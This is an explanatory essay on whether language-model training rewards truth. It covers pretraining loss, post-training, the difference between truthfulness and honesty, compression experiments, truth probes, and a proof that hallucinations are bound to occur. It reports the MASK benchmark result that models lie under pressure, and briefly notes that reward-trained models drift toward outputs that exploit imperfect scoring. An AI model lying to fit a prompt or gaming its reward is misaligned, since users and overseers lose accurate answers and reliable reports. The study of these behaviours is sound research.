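# Whether AI training contains a signal for truth, and what mathematics and code change

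## How language models are trained, and what would count as a truth signal

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict a huge collection of existing text, then train it on example answers and on scores for its own answers. Many people now use chatbots to look up facts, so it matters whether any of this training feedback depends on the facts. It isn't obvious that it does, because a model gets better at prediction by matching what somebody wrote, and later improves by producing whatever earns a high score. Mathematics and programming look like exceptions, because a computer can check answers in those fields.

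### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the lecture notes for Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*, a common word gets its own token, even a long one like "undoubtedly". A rare word or an odd spelling such as "beeaaaach" splits into several tokens, in the extreme case into single characters or bytes.

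Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and later stages of training make use of this variation.

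Pretraining is the first stage. The developer gathers text, mostly from the web but also from books, code and academic papers. One open collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens. Filters remove duplicates and score documents for quality, often by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia. At each position in the text, the training program then gives the model the preceding tokens, collects the model's probabilities for the next token and looks up which token actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is already in it.

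The penalty for a poor prediction is the cross-entropy loss. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf", and the model is predicting what comes after "is". If it gives "Virginia" a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If it gives "Virginia" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss at that position doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens.

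The training program averages the loss over many positions. It then calculates which small change to each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) would lower that average, makes the changes and moves on to more text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences that could teach it that roses are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Their list also includes "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn, by the same procedure, to associate professors with men.

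### Post-training

After pretraining, a model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards. Princeton NLP, a university research group, defines the term in its lectures as any training stage beyond next-token prediction.

It usually begins with example answers. Developers pair instructions with good responses and train the model on them, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe many others copied, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

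Reinforcement learning comes next. It is a loop of acting, receiving a reward and adjusting, and it doesn't require an example answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, introduces it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At first the controller switches the heater on and off at random. Switching the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one brings more reward, so training makes those choices more frequent, and the room settles near 70°F.

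With a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. Say the model samples eight answers and three end in 77, the correct sum. A small program extracts the final number from each answer, compares it with a stored 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the three rewarded answers. Over many rounds and questions, whatever tends to occur in rewarded answers becomes more common. That includes sound reasoning, but it can also include habits that just happened to accompany it.

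The reward usually covers the answer as a whole. If an answer contains nine true sentences and one false one, the training procedure receives a single number for all ten and no indication of which one is false.

Developers also restrain the process. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, write the usual objective as

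maximise: average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets how heavily it counts. Without the penalty, a model may drift into odd outputs that score well only because the scoring is imperfect.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program such as the prime-sum checker. Most current models have been through both. According to the recipe the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025, its R1 model went through a long stretch of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then a final stage that mixed checked problems with learned preferences. Lambert reports that in some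 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models for different skills and then merge them into one; Kimi K3 used nine. This makes it hard to tell which kind of feedback shaped a particular claim a chatbot makes.

### Truth, truthfulness, honesty, plausibility and calibration

Jurafsky and Martin remark that the training algorithms in their chapter have no way to enforce that the generated text is true. That is right, but feedback that doesn't enforce truth could still carry some information about it. To say how much, we need to distinguish several terms that people often use interchangeably.

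Philosophers disagree about what truth is, but a minimal notion is enough here. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) counts a statement as true if and only if it describes things as they are. "Jacob Zuma is the president of South Africa" was true in 2017, when Zuma held the office, but false in 2019, when he no longer did.

Truthfulness is the tendency of a speaker or system to assert what is true and avoid asserting what is false. A chatbot that named Zuma as South Africa's sitting president in 2019 was untruthful in that answer, whatever the reason for the error. A system can avoid asserting falsehoods by never asserting anything, which is why Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for both truthfulness and usefulness.

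A system is honest when it asserts what it believes. A chatbot trained only on text from before 2018 might believe that Zuma is president of South Africa. If it says so in 2019, it is being honest, but its answer is false. Evans and colleagues add a third property, being undeluded, which means believing only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it asserts only its beliefs, all of which are true. They still prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. One reason is that there is no settled way to find out what a model believes. Another is that if training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a model can earn both rewards by coming to believe that statement.

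Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but a stand-in can be measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. Each of its roughly 1,500 test cases pairs a factual claim with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, such as a request to draft a press statement. The benchmark counts a model as lying when what it writes under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate when its belief contradicts the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more often (a correlation of −0.60 between computation and honesty). The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them. The measurement is also imperfect, since a language model sorted the answers and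 the final verdicts matched hand labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. Still, sorting errors can't easily explain such a wide gap between the two correlations, so a rise in factual accuracy is poor evidence of a rise in honesty.

Plausibility is how likely a statement is, given the training text. The claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck appears often in print, so it is a plausible way to finish a sentence that begins "If you break a mirror". Evans and colleagues give it as an example of the falsehoods that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would produce by imitating human misconceptions.

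Calibration is how well a system's confidence, meaning the probabilities it states or assigns, matches how often its statements turn out right. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

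### The test for a truth signal

A truth signal is training feedback that depends on whether a claim is true, and not only on what people have written or believe about it. If the fact were different but every document, answer key and opinion stayed the same, such feedback would give the same model output a different score.

Evans and colleagues use a similar thought experiment to define an AI lie. They consider a range of similar situations in which the facts, or the speaker's information, differ, and ask whether the speaker's statements vary with the facts or with the speaker's advantage. The truth-signal test checks in the same way whether the feedback varies with the facts.

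Suppose a model forecasts a noon temperature of 20°C and its penalty is the gap between the forecast and a thermometer reading. If the air is at 20°C, the penalty is zero. If the air were at 15°C instead, while every weather site and resident still reported 20°C, the thermometer would read 15°C and the penalty would be five. This feedback passes the test because it changes with the temperature even when people's reports don't. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high would also pass, since its reading still changes with the temperature. The test checks whether the feedback depends on the fact, not how accurate the instrument is.

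Suppose a trivia game's answer key, written in 2017, lists Jacob Zuma as the president of South Africa. Zuma resigned in February 2018 and Cyril Ramaphosa succeeded him, but the game will still mark "Zuma" correct and "Ramaphosa" wrong until somebody edits the key. So the feedback depends on the written answer, even after the fact has changed. If an editor updates the key, the score will reflect the fact, but only because the editor's beliefs changed, and the test holds beliefs fixed.

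Feedback can fail this strict test and still teach a model many truths. People learn nearly everything they know about South African politics from other people, and a careful answer key is right most of the time because its author checked the facts. The test is strict in order to distinguish training on the written record from training on the facts. Both push a model in the same direction as long as the record is correct. They differ where the record is wrong, out of date or silent, and there a model trained only on the record has nothing to correct it.

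Whether running a program provides a truth signal depends on which fact is being checked. Lambert's example is a function, fib(n), that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with a unit test (a small automatic check) that fib(10) returns 55. Suppose the code contains a mistake and returns 34, although everyone who has read it is sure it returns 55. The computer runs the code, the check fails and the reward is 0. The feedback therefore carries a truth signal about the claim "this function returns 55 when given 10". For the claim "the tenth Fibonacci number is 55", the same check is only an answer key, because a person typed the 55 into it.

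Mathematics also needs a small adjustment, because "change the fact" has no clear meaning there. The primes below 20 add up to 77 in every possible state of affairs. The test can instead compare two claims that people believe equally firmly, one true and one false, and check whether the feedback tells them apart. A program that adds up the primes can tell a true total from a false one, whatever anyone expects the total to be.

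Language models learn mostly from four kinds of feedback, which differ in what they score and where the score comes from. The last kind involves a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof in a formal language only if each step follows from the axioms and rules. A well-known example is the kernel of Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs.

| Feedback | What it scores | Who or what supplies the score |
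|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The probability that the model gave to the next token of a document or an example answer | The text itself, and so whoever or whatever wrote it |
| Human approval | A whole answer, often in comparison with another answer to the same prompt | People who rate or compare answers, usually through a reward model that predicts their choices |
| Checked answer | A final answer, or the behaviour of a program on chosen inputs | A program that compares the answer with a stored one or runs tests, together with whoever wrote the stored answer or the tests |
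| Formal proof | Every step of a proof in a formal language | A proof checker, such as the Lean kernel, applying fixed axioms and rules |

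## Why fitting the training text differs from being true

Pretraining compares a model's output only with text, never with the things the text describes. One could argue from this that pretraining contains no truth signal.

### The two-worlds argument

1. The pretraining loss depends only on the training text and on the probabilities the model gives to its tokens.
2. If two worlds contain the same training text but differ in some fact, the same training procedure therefore produces the same model in both.
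3. A truth signal about that fact would have to score the same output differently in the two worlds.
4. So pretraining contains no truth signal about that fact.

Suppose a parish clerk in 1790 recorded a baby's date of birth as 3 May. The baby became a famous poet, and every biography copies the date from the register. The clerk may have been right, or the birth may have been on 2 May and the clerk misheard, but everything written since is the same in both cases. A model that gives the "3" in "3 May" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 there in either case. A model that gives 0.9 to "2" has at most 0.1 left for "3", so its loss is at least 2.30 in either case, which means that training penalises the right answer if the clerk misheard.

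The first premise can still hold when developers choose their text. An editor who throws out documents she thinks are false brings her judgement into the training, but she has read the same biographies in both worlds, so she makes the same choices. The argument wouldn't apply to temperatures if a filter kept only the weather reports that matched thermometer readings, because the training text would then change with the weather. It still applies to filters that score documents by their resemblance to Wikipedia, because they only compare text with other text.

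The second premise needs a small correction. Training starts from random parameter values and takes documents in random order, so two runs on identical text can produce somewhat different models. But this randomness doesn't depend on the poet's birthday, so the possible models and their probabilities are the same in both worlds.

The third premise is true by definition, but the definition holds the text fixed, and in reality the text usually changes when the facts do. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how easily the text could have stayed the same. A single writing error could make the text wrong about the poet's birthday. For "Paris is in France" to be false with the text unchanged, mapmakers, tax offices and millions of travellers would all have to be wrong in the same way. The loss is computed from the text alone in both cases, but only the birthday gives much cause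 for worry.

### Coherence, correspondence and Bishop Stubbs

Philosophers have argued about a similar gap for more than a century. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true because of how things are in the world. On the coherence theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements. Coherence has to mean more than consistency, because two statements can each be consistent with the set and still contradict each other. Some defenders therefore require the set to entail the statement, while others require the statements to support and explain one another. They also disagree about whether the set is what people believe now, what people would believe at the end of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe.

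In *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Bertrand Russell used the sentence "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" to argue against the coherence theory of truth. Stubbs, an English historian, was never hanged. A novelist could invent a victim, a trial and newspaper reports that fit the sentence, and the invented system might be just as coherent as the true one, so coherence alone can't explain why the sentence is false. The philosopher Harold Joachim, whom Russell was criticizing, had appealed to experience to pick out a single system. Russell answered that a reader can also experience the hanging, by picturing it without believing it. The only experience that would help Joachim is the grasp of particular truths, which already assumes the notion of truth he was trying to explain.

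Defenders of the theory reply that truth is coherence with a set of statements that people believe, not with just any set. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which replaces the bishop with Jane Austen, nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, say that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view that now goes by that name. Russell may therefore have refuted a position that hardly anyone took. His example still shows that a statement can fit a large body of other statements and be false.

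The same point applies to pretraining. If the training text contained a full and consistent record of the Stubbs trial, a model would lower its loss by learning it. Facts that nobody recorded are also a problem for both the coherence theory and pretraining. The encyclopedia's example is the number of sentences that Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. There is presumably a true answer, but no set of beliefs includes it, and a model could not learn it from any text.

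Pretraining also differs from the coherence theory of truth because it is a procedure, while the theory is a claim about what truth is. Developers can think that truth is correspondence to the facts and still use text as evidence, much as the philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested treating coherence as a good but fallible test of truth.

Training text contradicts itself. It includes astronomy textbooks and flat-earth forums, and a model lowers its loss by continuing each in its own manner. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) see no reason to demand logical consistency of a model whose only task is to match inconsistent text. "Coherence with the training text" therefore has to mean agreement with its patterns and claims, including those that contradict each other.

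The defence that only sets of believed statements count doesn't apply to pretraining, because the loss is calculated the same way for a sentence in a novel as for one in a sincere report. A model can learn to tell novels from news as kinds of text, but a false sentence in a news report isn't harder to predict just because it is false.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

A model that fits the training text should still recover much of what people have found out, because the world affects what they write. People write that Paris is in France because it is, and they have usually looked, measured or asked somebody who did. This is why pretrained models get so many facts right. How well it works depends on the kind of errors people make.

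Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and of a hundred documents that give the year it opened, forty are right. The other sixty are wrong because of typing errors and bad memories, and they are spread evenly over twenty other years, so each wrong year appears three times. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, with 0.40 for 1932 and 0.03 for each of the other years. The model's most probable answer is then right, even though most of the documents are wrong.

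Now suppose the sixty wrong documents all copied 1931 from the same guidebook. The average loss becomes

average loss = −0.6 ln p(1931) − 0.4 ln p(1932)

A model that gives 0.6 to 1931 and 0.4 to 1932 has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that gives 0.1 to 1931 and 0.9 to 1932 is much closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.42. Training will push it back towards the guidebook's date. More documents with the same mixture won't help, because they only let the model estimate the mixture more precisely.

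Real text contains more than a list of years, and may include a sentence such as "the guidebooks give 1931, but the opening was in 1932". A model can then learn that engineers' records and guidebooks disagree, and its answer will depend on which of them the question resembles. So text can correct a shared error, as long as somebody has noticed it and written about it.

*TruthfulQA*, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, tests models on questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and measures how often the models repeat the mistake. It is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since added a great deal of post-training, and the questions and their correct answers have been on the web for years. A chatbot's score today is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining does by itself.

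Krestnikov (2026) tested this more cleanly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics with deliberate errors. When 60% of the solutions in the text followed one consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 85% when 70% of the solutions followed the false rule, and to 90% when 80% did. The models had only 3.5 million parameters, but they behaved as the guidebook example predicts.

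When the errors in the training text were random, the models favoured correct solutions more than frequency alone would explain. In one test, the text contained four different random errors for every correct solution. A model that only copied frequencies would put 20% of its probability on the correct solution, but a model with 86 million parameters put 36% there.

### Is the truth easier to compress?

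Compression is one possible source of a signal for truth. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the text into a smaller file. A true rule such as a(b + c) = ab + ac is short and generates any number of correct answers. Unrelated errors follow no such rule, so a compressor must store each one separately. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the true rule but not the errors. If this were generally so, pretraining would favour truth even though its loss depends only on text.

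To test this idea, Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems, such as expanding 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and checked the correct solutions with a computer algebra program. Each problem appeared twice, once with its correct solution, which ends in 2x + 15 for this example, and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, the wrong solution contained an unpredictable error that might, for example, make it end in 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, it followed one false rule throughout, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

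The scoring needs care. The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. Imagine that a problem has eight possible random errors and that the model merely copies frequencies. It gives the correct answer 0.5 and each error 0.0625. The correct answer wins every such comparison, though the model has no preference for correctness at all. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the generator could produce:

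correct share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + sum of p over all possible errors)

By this measure, a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%.

The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a share of 59.0% when the errors were random. The usual pairwise test gave 87.4% for the same model, which greatly exaggerates its preference for correct answers. The share was 59.4% with a second set of texts, in which each problem appeared once, with either a right or a wrong solution. Smaller models showed no preference on the first set, but those with at least 12 million parameters did on the second. Low scores in small models are hard to interpret, because a model that hasn't learned the arithmetic also spreads its probability over wrong answers. In a related calibration, a 3.5-million-parameter model that had seen only correct solutions scored 64.1%, while a perfect measure would have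 given 100%.

When the false answers followed a consistent rule, models of every size from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters favored the correct answer in only 43.5% to 48.8% of cases. Krestnikov attributes the results below 50% to length, since the false answers were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to receive higher probability. On this explanation, the models favored neither the true rule nor the false one.

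The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced the names of people, places and organisations. When each name always had the same replacement, models chose the original paragraph over the false one 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the replacements were random, they chose the original about 70% of the time. This isn't evidence of a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight replaced names, which allowed so many false versions that a model that copied frequencies would have chosen the original in nearly every comparison.

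A further experiment separated the effect of falsehood from that of predictability. Each wrong answer in the training text was the true product of a multiplication problem plus an offset. In one version, a single visible digit of the problem determined which of ten offsets in a table was used. For example, if the table gave 3 for the digit 2, a problem keyed to that digit with a true answer of 84 would have 87 as its false answer. A model can learn this pattern. In other versions, the offset depended on more digits or was random. Krestnikov scored all these versions against the same set of possible wrong answers, and also trained models on one consistent false rule for comparison. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

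| How the text chose its wrong answer | Correct share (copying frequencies gives about 50%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, a pattern the models did not learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From two or three visible digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| From one visible digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The wrong answers were equally false in every row, but they differed in how well a model could predict them. The correct answer's advantage disappeared as the errors became predictable. In the last row, the correct answer still had a larger probability than the one false answer used in the text, at 65.1% in the 474-million-parameter model, so the row doesn't show that models came to prefer the falsehood. A share below 50% may also mean that the model was less sure of the correct answer, but Krestnikov had deleted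 the model weights that could have been used to check.

Krestnikov once thought these results confirmed the compression explanation but has withdrawn the claim. The first version of the paper said that the preference for truth grows as the false system takes longer to describe. To test this, Krestnikov used text with false rules picked at random from a set. Going from two rules to ten raised the score on the pairwise test from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The pairwise score rose because more answers shared the false probability. In a second experiment, the false rules had 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants, and the correct share didn't rise with the number of constants either. Compression may still contribute, since a predictable error also takes less space to store, but the experiments don't measure it.

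That second experiment also produced the one exception to the finding about consistent rules. When the false rule had a single constant, the models favoured the truth, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher shares in the smaller models. This false rule was as regular as the others, and Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule decides the outcome.

A defender of the compression idea can also argue that real falsehoods usually end up conflicting with other facts. A model that accepted a false claim about chemistry, for example, would have to store exceptions wherever the claim conflicted with facts about cooking, medicine and industry. One of Krestnikov's results gives this some support. When the problems included checks that linked different kinds of task, models with a consistent false rule chose the correct answer 60.5% to 70.9% of the time, compared with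 about half without the checks. However, these are pairwise scores, and nobody has repeated the test with the corrected measure.

All these results come from a single-author preprint on models far smaller than commercial ones, and nearly all involve artificial mathematics. Each of the larger models processed less than half as much text as its training set contained, often with only two runs per condition. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design showed only a marginal preference against random errors. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial systems. Still, the compression objection is a general claim that training on text favours truth, so a controlled counterexample counts against it even at small scale. The results still support a preference for patterns the model can learn. Nature follows regular patterns, so this preference will often help with physics or arithmetic. It doesn't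 help with the poet's birthday, because "2 May" is no shorter than "3 May".

### Representations of truth inside the model

Another objection comes from research on activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer as it processes a sentence. Researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true. A common method averages the activations for many true statements and for many false ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe then classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. If such probes work, the model has learned something about truth from text alone.

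Probing works less well than early reports suggested. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question three assumptions behind most probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, which leaves no place for statements the model has learned nothing about. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. A researcher can check a map and label "Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has learned nothing about where it is. The third is that the last token, often a full stop, carries the information. But "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true or false at "Latvia", before the full stop.

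Their own probe examines every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. To test it, they wrote new statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, partly because models may have seen older benchmarks in training. The "neither" statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 open models, common probes failed to find a direction that was reliable across settings, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The models did not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, and they had a separate internal signal for statements that were neither.

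These models therefore contain something that a probe can find, though it is messier than a single truth direction. Even a perfect probe wouldn't supply the missing truth signal. The two worlds in the poet's birthday example produce the same model with the same activations, so a probe gives the same reading for "born on 3 May" in both. The probe may be detecting what the text supports, which matches what is true for most statements in a test set. To separate the two, researchers would need false statements that the text supports, and they can only label those as false if somebody has discovered the error.

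Even if a model represents truth internally, that also doesn't mean training rewards it for stating the truth. A model that has learned which medical claims are sound can use that knowledge to predict both a pharmacology textbook and an advertisement for a miracle cure, because the advertisement will make unsound claims. Its loss is lower when it writes the textbook truthfully and the advertisement falsely. The finished chatbots that Ren and colleagues tested under pressure behaved similarly.

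The representation could still be useful later. If post-training rewards true answers, it may only have to connect the model's answers to information the model already has, which should be easier than teaching the facts from scratch. The connection would depend on the post-training reward, since the text loss doesn't require it.

### Does a pretrained model have beliefs?

Hofweber and colleagues reach a related conclusion through a philosophical argument. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their answer relies on the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If you believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant and you aren't, that alone makes your belief defective, even if it gives you confidence in the kitchen, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining it just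 because it's false.

Hofweber and colleagues ask what would make an internal state of a pretrained model defective. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token, so its states are supposed to contribute to good predictions. A state that does so isn't defective, even if it represents the world inaccurately. This holds even if the model builds a detailed internal picture of the world. If a simpler but inaccurate picture predicted the text better, nothing would be wrong with it by the standard of pretraining. They conclude that these states don't have truth as their standard of correctness, and so aren't beliefs.

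One reply is that a thing can have its own standard of correctness even when it serves a further purpose. A delivery company uses a street map to deliver parcels, but a map that puts a street in the wrong place is still inaccurate. Evolution presumably shaped human beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and we still call a useful false belief a mistake. By the same reasoning, a state that helps prediction by representing the world might have truth as its standard after all. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that a street map has its standard because people made it to show where streets are, and nobody sets such a standard for a state inside a pretrained model. The dispute then depends on what gives anything a function, which philosophers haven't settled. The two-worlds argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because it is about what the training feedback responds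 to, not beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. When people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness, and training adjusts the model to earn better ratings, truth can become part of what those states are for. The researchers also think a developer could get the same result by pretraining on text chosen for its truth. Text that was true by luck wouldn't be enough, because a function depends on what something is supposed to do.

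They acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that a rater rewards what she believes to be true, so the model's states may be connected to her beliefs rather than to the truth. In the poet's case, raters in both worlds have read the same biographies and will approve of "3 May". One could defend their view by separating the purpose of the feedback from its accuracy. A history exam is meant to reward true answers, even if the answer key contains an error. Similarly, fine-tuning might make truth the standard for a model's states even if the ratings don't depend on whether a particular claim is true. A model could then have beliefs in the full philosophical sense, some of them false, and receive no feedback that would correct the false ones.

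Hofweber and colleagues also consider a model connected to a camera, but they note that a camera shows only how things appear, a worry philosophers have long raised about human eyes too. For training, though, a camera is more like the thermometer in the earlier forecasting example than like a rater. If a developer trained a model to predict what a camera pointed at a table would record next, the loss would depend on where the cups are, unlike the loss on a written description of the table.

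## Why error-free text still yields plausible falsehoods

A pretrained model would write falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this under stated assumptions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also argue that the way developers grade models helps the falsehoods survive post-training. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI. An earlier version of the paper appeared as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

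A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Copying one false sentence from the web wouldn't explain three different answers.

### From writing statements to judging them

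The proof compares writing statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. A model that writes many true statements and few false ones must in effect be able to tell them apart. If the training text doesn't contain enough information to do that, the model will write some false statements.

Suppose a source produces one-sentence documents, each giving the birthday of one of 1,000 people, and each person comes up equally often. Ignoring 29 February, there are 365,000 possible sentences, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. The source produces only true ones. A model has all 1,000 names, but its training sample includes only 800 of the birthdays. It gives each of those 800 sentences a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads the same 1/1,000 evenly over the 365 dates, so each date gets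 1/365,000.

1. Write a quiz. Half of its sentences are true ones drawn from the source, and half are false ones drawn evenly from the 364,000.
2. Use the model to take the quiz. Accept a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of false sentences, which is 1/364,000 here. This accepts the 800 familiar sentences and rejects everything else, because 1/365,000 is just below the threshold. The model judges every false sentence correctly but wrongly rejects the 200 true sentences it never saw. They make up 20% of the true half, so the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong.
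3. Count any false sentences that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/728,000 of the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/364,000. Such a sentence therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing falsehoods as to its quiz errors. In this example there are none.
4. Count the true sentences that the model rejects. The source produces them 20% of the time, and the model also writes sentences from below the threshold 20% of the time. Hardly any of that 20% can be true. There are at most 1,000 true sentences below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/364,000, which adds up to less than 0.3%. The rest must be false.

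Adding steps 3 and 4 gives the general result:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of false ones, counting only plausible statements. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. V can include "I don't know".
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the source and the model produce statements that the model would accept in the quiz.

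The bound includes a factor of 2 because true statements make up only half the quiz. In the example, δ is zero, since the source and the model both produce the 800 familiar sentences 80% of the time. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

The formula must also hold for models that never write a falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check several cases in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. A model that matches the source perfectly gets almost nothing wrong in the quiz, so the bound is about zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" also makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because the source rarely writes that. A model that only repeats the 800 sentences it has seen makes no errors either. It produces those sentences 100% of the time and the source produces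 them 80% of the time, so δ is 0.2, which cancels the quiz errors. A model that lacks some of the facts can therefore avoid errors only if its δ is large.

### Why the training loss pushes towards calibration

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the source produces accepted statements 80% of the time and the model only 60% of the time. Multiply the model's probability for every accepted statement by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The average loss changes by

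ln(1 + 0.6(s − 1)) − 0.8 ln s

With s = 1.1, the loss falls by about 0.018. It keeps falling until s reaches about 2.67, when the model also produces accepted statements 80% of the time. In general, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is equal in magnitude to δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s therefore lowers the loss, and training is designed to find such improvements. Kalai and colleagues assume only that the model is flexible enough to approximate this simple rescaling.

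The argument is about the average loss on fresh text from the source. A model can do very well on text it has already seen by memorising it. The model that repeats its 800 sentences fails on fresh text because it gives the other 200 true sentences zero probability, which makes the loss on them infinite.

Even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero, like the forecaster who says "30%" every day. Evidence suggests that real pretrained models meet stricter definitions of calibration. The preprint reproduces a chart from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, though the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

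If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects the lack of information. But the program that generates text then picks one date at random and writes it as a flat assertion, which is overconfident because it will be false 364 times out of 365.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't fix this. Suppose 30% of people asked for a certain person's birthday give the date and 70% say they don't know. A calibrated model will also give a date 30% of the time, but it will pick the date at random, whereas the people who gave one knew it. The theorem covers this case, because "I don't know" counts as a valid statement and the training text can contain any amount of it.

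### The singleton rate

To turn the general bound into a number, we need to know how often the model will meet facts it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. We can see why by removing each record in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other 99, which it fails to do for exactly 20 of the records.

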